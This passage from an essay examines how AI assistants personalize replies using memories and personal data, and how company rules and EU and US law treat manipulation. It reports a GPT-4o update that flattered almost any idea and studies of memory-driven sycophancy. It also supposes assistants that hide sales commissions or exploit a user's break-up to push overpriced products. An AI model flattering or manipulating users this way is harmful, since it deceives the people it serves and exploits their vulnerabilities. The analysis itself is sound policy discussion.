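The detector also missed 61 messages that contained sensitive information, about one leak in six, and the version that asked only about detected risks would have sent those without asking. So there is good evidence that this design made people feel more in control, but much weaker evidence that it made them better at catching leaks. People whose agent had missed a leak did tend to trust it less, so their trust depended at least partly on how well it worked.

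### Safer, or only less careful?

A critic can argue from Tucker's results that offering people control is a way to make them less wary. Advertisers were using the same data as before, but people had stopped worrying about it and clicked on the ads. The option "Don't mention this again" could work the same way for Dana's assistant, since it leaves the original conversation in her history. If she chooses it for her break-up, she may become less wary of the assistant's advice, even though the break-up could still affect it.

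A defender of controls can reply that Facebook's users had good reason to relax, because they actually had more control over their information. Some may have wanted to support the charity from the start but been put off by seeing their own details in an ad, in which case the new settings would have helped them do what they wanted. It would also be perverse to deny people control in order to keep them nervous enough to be careful.

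That last point seems right, but instead of opposing controls, critics can ask for ones that change what the company does as well as what people see. Wei and colleagues, for example, want people to be able to turn off adaptation to body signals without losing the service, and want the switch to remove both the data and the instructions for using that data. The equivalent for Dana would be a switch that keeps the break-up out of everything the model receives.

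More clicks and higher trust would fit either side's account. Varying the quality of the advice, which can separate informative cues from manipulative ones, would work for privacy settings too. An assistant could recommend good meal kits to some people and bad ones to others, with and without a setting. These invented results show what each side would expect:

| | Accepted a good kit | Accepted a bad kit | Difference |
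|---|---|---|---|
| No setting | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| The setting helps people judge | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| The setting lowers their guard | 70% | 40% | 30 points |

A test that used only good kits would give the same encouraging result in the last two rows.

A defender could fairly object that a privacy setting is meant to protect Dana's information, not to help her judge meal kits. Researchers should then test whether her trust depends on how much the setting protects. They could give one group a setting that removes a memory from everything the model receives, give another a setting that only stops the assistant from mentioning it, and explain accurately what each one does. The first group should trust its setting more. If both groups trust their settings equally, the second group feels reassured even though the model can still receive the memory.

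## Where do developers and lawmakers draw the line?

If people trust a setting that hides a memory as much as one that removes it, a company gains little by offering removal, though it may still do so on principle or because the law requires it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published rules or promises about how their assistants should treat people, and the European Union and some American states have laws that partly overlap with them. Most of these rules would let Dana's assistant use her name, her slang and even her break-up, but they restrict it more when it has something to sell her.

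### What the companies tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values the company wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic generally favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules", so Claude has to judge, for example, whether to mention a user's break-up when answering a question about pasta.

The January 2026 version still limits how Claude may influence people. Claude may change people's minds with evidence and good arguments, and may appeal to their emotions only if the appeal is accurate and relevant. It shouldn't flatter people, exploit psychological weaknesses, or encourage them to rely on it more than is good for them. Anthropic also tells Claude that if it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

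Stating Dana's allergy easily passes the disclosure test. "You said you hate cooking for one, and the kit would help" could pass too, if it is true and the kit is good. Using slang because it sells more kits would fail, since few people would be comfortable admitting to that. A guilt trip might pass because it is already visible, but it would break the rule on emotional appeals.

Anthropic acknowledges that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate than rules. It thinks firm rules make most sense when mistakes would be very serious, when judgement may not be robust enough, or when a lack of commitments would create "exploitable incentives for manipulation". Paid recommendations seem to fall into the last category. Outsiders could check whether an assistant ever uses personal details to promote a sponsor's product, but would struggle to check whether it did so with good judgement.

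OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), commits the company to not letting anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation and to safeguarding people's privacy when they talk to its models. Personalization in ChatGPT also must not override any rule ranked above a "guideline", the type of rule that is easiest to override. Dana's taste for slang can therefore change the tone of an answer but can't lift the ban on manipulation.

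Google has been more specific about when Gemini should mention personal information. Woodward writes that Gemini will try to "reference or explain" the information it took from a person's connected apps, so that the person can check it. People can also ask for the same answer without personalization. Google has trained Gemini not to make proactive assumptions about people's health and other sensitive data, according to *Google Unfurls Personal Intelligence Feature for Gemini Amid Growing Privacy Concerns*.

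These two aims can conflict. Explaining why a recipe serves one person would mean mentioning the break-up, which is the remark Dana disliked. The caution about health could also harm the user. If Dana had never told Gemini about her allergy, but her email contained a receipt for an adrenaline injector, leaving out the pine nuts would mean making an assumption about her health. Most people with an allergy would want Gemini to make that assumption, or at least to ask.

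### Written rules and actual behaviour

A published rule is poor evidence of how a model behaves. In its February 2025 Model Spec, which *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026) quotes, OpenAI instructed the assistant not to "just say 'yes' to everything (like a sycophant)". Two months later, it released a GPT-4o update that made the model praise almost any idea.

OpenAI doesn't claim that its models always follow its Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the document "a north star" and present tests that measure how closely the models follow it. Testing a model's answers can reveal flattery, but OpenAI would also have to study its users to find out whether a remembered detail changes what they buy.

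The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* raises a similar doubt about Anthropic's document, because language models tend to affirm people and mirror their beliefs. Jain and colleagues found that a memory profile made Claude Sonnet 4 more sycophantic, but that model came out before the January 2026 constitution. PersistBench found a high rate of irrelevant memories with Gemini 3 Pro, but it tested the model without the safeguards Google has built into Personal Intelligence. Neither result shows how well the current products follow their makers' rules.

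### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Companies can change their own rules at any time, but they can't change the EU's AI Act, which has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. Suppose Dana lives in the EU and her assistant, which earns a hidden commission, uses her slang and her break-up to sell her a meal kit that costs twice as much as an equally good one. This would break the ban only if it met all the conditions in Article 5(1)(a).

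To fall under the EU ban, an assistant must first use a prohibited technique. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes these as "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Subliminal techniques include images shown too briefly to notice and sounds too quiet to hear. Dana can read every word of the slang, so it isn't subliminal, but concealing the commission could well be deceptive.

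The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even if a company doesn't mean to manipulate people, though the word "purposefully" suggests otherwise. That would matter if the company had just kept whichever wording sold best, which is the kind of carelessness Klenk had in mind. The Forum describes the ban as aimed at influence that people don't notice. The Act's preamble also includes techniques that people are aware of but can't resist, so a company couldn't escape the ban just by being open about a guilt trip.

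The technique must also materially distort Dana's behaviour, or be intended to. It does this if it appreciably impairs her ability to make an informed decision, so that she chooses something she otherwise wouldn't have. If she would have bought the expensive kit anyway, the assistant hasn't changed her decision, though the company may still have intended it to.

Finally, the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how vulnerable the people are, and how the harm adds up over time and across many people. Dana's loss of a few euros on dinner would almost certainly not be significant. A regulator might argue that the same trick used on ten million customers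 does significant harm, but it is unclear whether small losses to many people would count.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, with the same requirement of significant harm. It covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". A break-up doesn't fit easily into any of these. The Commission's examples, as listed by the British law firm Wiggin, include deceptive personalized offers to older people and predatory loans aimed at people in poor postcodes. The ban could also cover a mental-health chatbot that exploited its users.

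The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) distinguish prohibited manipulation from "lawful persuasion", such as personalized recommendations based on transparent algorithms and people's preferences. Under the guidelines, personalized advertising isn't manipulative in itself. The guidelines aren't binding, and courts may read the AI Act differently, but they give companies a good reason to think that using an ordinary personal cue is legal.

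### Profiling under data protection law

The GDPR regulates the use of personal data, whether or not an assistant has manipulated anyone. This includes profiling, which means using automated processing to evaluate aspects of a person such as their health, interests or behaviour. A memory system that infers that Dana lives alone and dislikes cooking is probably profiling her.

Profiling is legal if the company has a lawful basis for it, tells people about it, and uses the data only for purposes compatible with the original ones. Health data needs a stronger justification, usually explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection can extend to information that someone could use to infer a sensitive fact, so it could cover the receipt for the injector as well as a note reading "allergic to nuts".

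People can also object to profiling for direct marketing, and the company must then stop. That gives Dana a defence against personalized sales pitches, provided she knows about them. The GDPR has a stricter rule for decisions that software makes alone, but it applies only if they have legal or similarly significant effects, so it would cover refusing someone a loan but not choosing their pasta.

### The Digital Fairness Act

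On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would apply more broadly to everyday selling. It would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices, which the Commission says dates from before the "data and attention economy". The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree before it became law, and they could still change it.

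EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would ban online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The ban would apply to any business with an online interface and, unlike the AI Act, wouldn't require significant harm. That could make it much easier to use against the assistant with the hidden commission, but it is debatable whether the wording of a single reply counts as interface design.

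The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). A companion app that used "one more thing" to stop people leaving could therefore be influencing a decision that the law protects, even if they bought nothing.

Dana's break-up might count for more under this proposal than under the AI Act. Sibony and colleagues welcome the proposal's recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. However, the circumstance must be grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects to this condition in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026). She thinks loneliness, exhaustion or distress can change how anyone responds to pressure. Under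 the condition, Dana might qualify as vulnerable on the night of the break-up but not on an ordinary evening months later, even if mentioning the break-up still helped to sell her a kit.

Article 12 would stop businesses from targeting ads through profiling based on health or other specially protected data, so they couldn't use the allergy this way. Information about a break-up usually isn't specially protected. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's preferred option had included a broader ban on personalized ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but Article 12 doesn't contain it.

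Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, including certain interactions with AI. East Money (2026), a Chinese financial news site, reported that a leaked draft covered AI systems that prolong conversations by simulating human relationships. Companies would mostly have to let people switch such features off. The Commission considered having them off by default for everyone but decided against it, partly because this might disrupt business models and users' experience.

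The EU KIDS Act, a separate proposal from September 2026, would give children more protection. Roeingh (2026) writes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that chatbots open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". This would apply to general chatbots as well as companions. If Dana were fifteen, an assistant that greeted her by name, typed like her friends and kept asking about her break-up might violate this rule, although each cue could be harmless by itself. Roeingh asks how a company could test for a dependency that may take a long time to develop.

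### American chatbot laws

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices in general. Hiding a commission could be deceptive. A practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh, so using someone's name when they don't want it would fall far short of that standard.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, defines a companion partly by whether it retains information from earlier sessions to personalize the conversation and keep the user engaged. The law requires a companion to remind people that it isn't human and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, but it doesn't limit what the companion may remember.

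California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements and adds protections for minors, such as reminders to take a break. An earlier draft would have banned companion chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, which can encourage compulsive use, but legislators removed the ban.

Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots is narrower but addresses the critics' worry much more directly. It bars these chatbots from using what someone types to decide which products to advertise to them or how to present the ads. If Dana had described her break-up to a therapy chatbot in Utah, the company couldn't have used that conversation to target her with a meal-kit ad. The law probably wouldn't cover a general assistant she confided in.

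### What the rules miss

Here is how the cues would probably fare in the EU today:

| What the assistant does | Developers' own rules | EU law in force |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out nuts, with or without saying why | Allowed, though Google prefers an explanation | Allowed, usually with explicit consent to use health data |
| Uses Dana's name | Allowed | Allowed |
| Copies her slang | Allowed | Allowed |
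| Mentions the break-up | Allowed, but often poor judgement | Allowed if the company may use that data |
| Uses slang or the break-up to sell an overpriced kit, and hides its commission | Against Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules on manipulation | Hiding the commission is probably illegal under consumer law; the slang probably isn't |

The personalization cues that people complain about most are legal, and mostly should be. It is annoying when an assistant uses your name and you don't want it to, but a law that treated this as an injury would also apply to ordinary behavior, such as a waiter addressing a customer by name. Usually, the worst outcome is that the user turns the feature off.

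Silent tailoring has the opposite problem. An assistant that timed its suggestions for Dana's weak moments on Sundays could cost her a lot over a year, but she would have no single suggestion to complain about, and only the company would have the data needed to show a regulator the pattern.

### Would stricter rules cost useful services?

Supporters of stricter rules think current law addresses the wrong problem. DSA Observatory (2026) argues that existing laws deal with improper influence on particular choices but not with the conflict of interest that produces it: companies want people's time, attention and money. This describes the Sunday suggestions well, where no single purchase would look suspicious. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* adds that chatbots use emotional tricks to keep people engaged. De Freitas and colleagues' tests support this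 for companion apps but didn't cover ordinary assistants.

Domínguez de Olazábal mainly objects that an off switch leaves users to protect themselves from features that companies design and test to hold their attention. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* that Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, fears the switches will become a new "stupid cookie banner". A switch is also little use against tailoring that nobody notices.

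The Commission replies that many adults like these features. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, gave the example of "streaks" in exercise and language apps, which count consecutive days of practice. Memory is an even better example, because if it were off by default, many people with allergies would have to repeat them to the assistant, and some would forget to. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in, but that figure excludes everyone who opposed action.

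ITIF rejects the category of "addictive design". Its head of European tech policy, Patrick Grady, says there is no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "excessive" use could cover books and television. He has a point about the word "addictive", but a hidden sales pitch can be unfair even to someone who rarely uses an assistant.

Industry's better argument, made by the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025), is that existing laws already address manipulative design. The association also says a general duty of "fairness by design" would be too vague. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but says the practices have spread anyway because regulators have to prove unfairness through complicated legal assessments.

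The dispute is largely about who has to prove what. DIGITALEUROPE also objects to reversing the burden of proof. That objection is reasonable for most products, since a company shouldn't have to prove every button harmless, but it is less persuasive when only the company can run the necessary test. Requiring a company to compare sponsored recommendations with and without personal data, and to show regulators the results, would add some cost, but an assistant could still remember a user's nut allergy.

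A ban like Utah's, extended to general assistants, would be simpler to enforce. Dana would miss the occasional useful offer, such as a discount on nut-free pesto, but she could still ask her assistant to find one.
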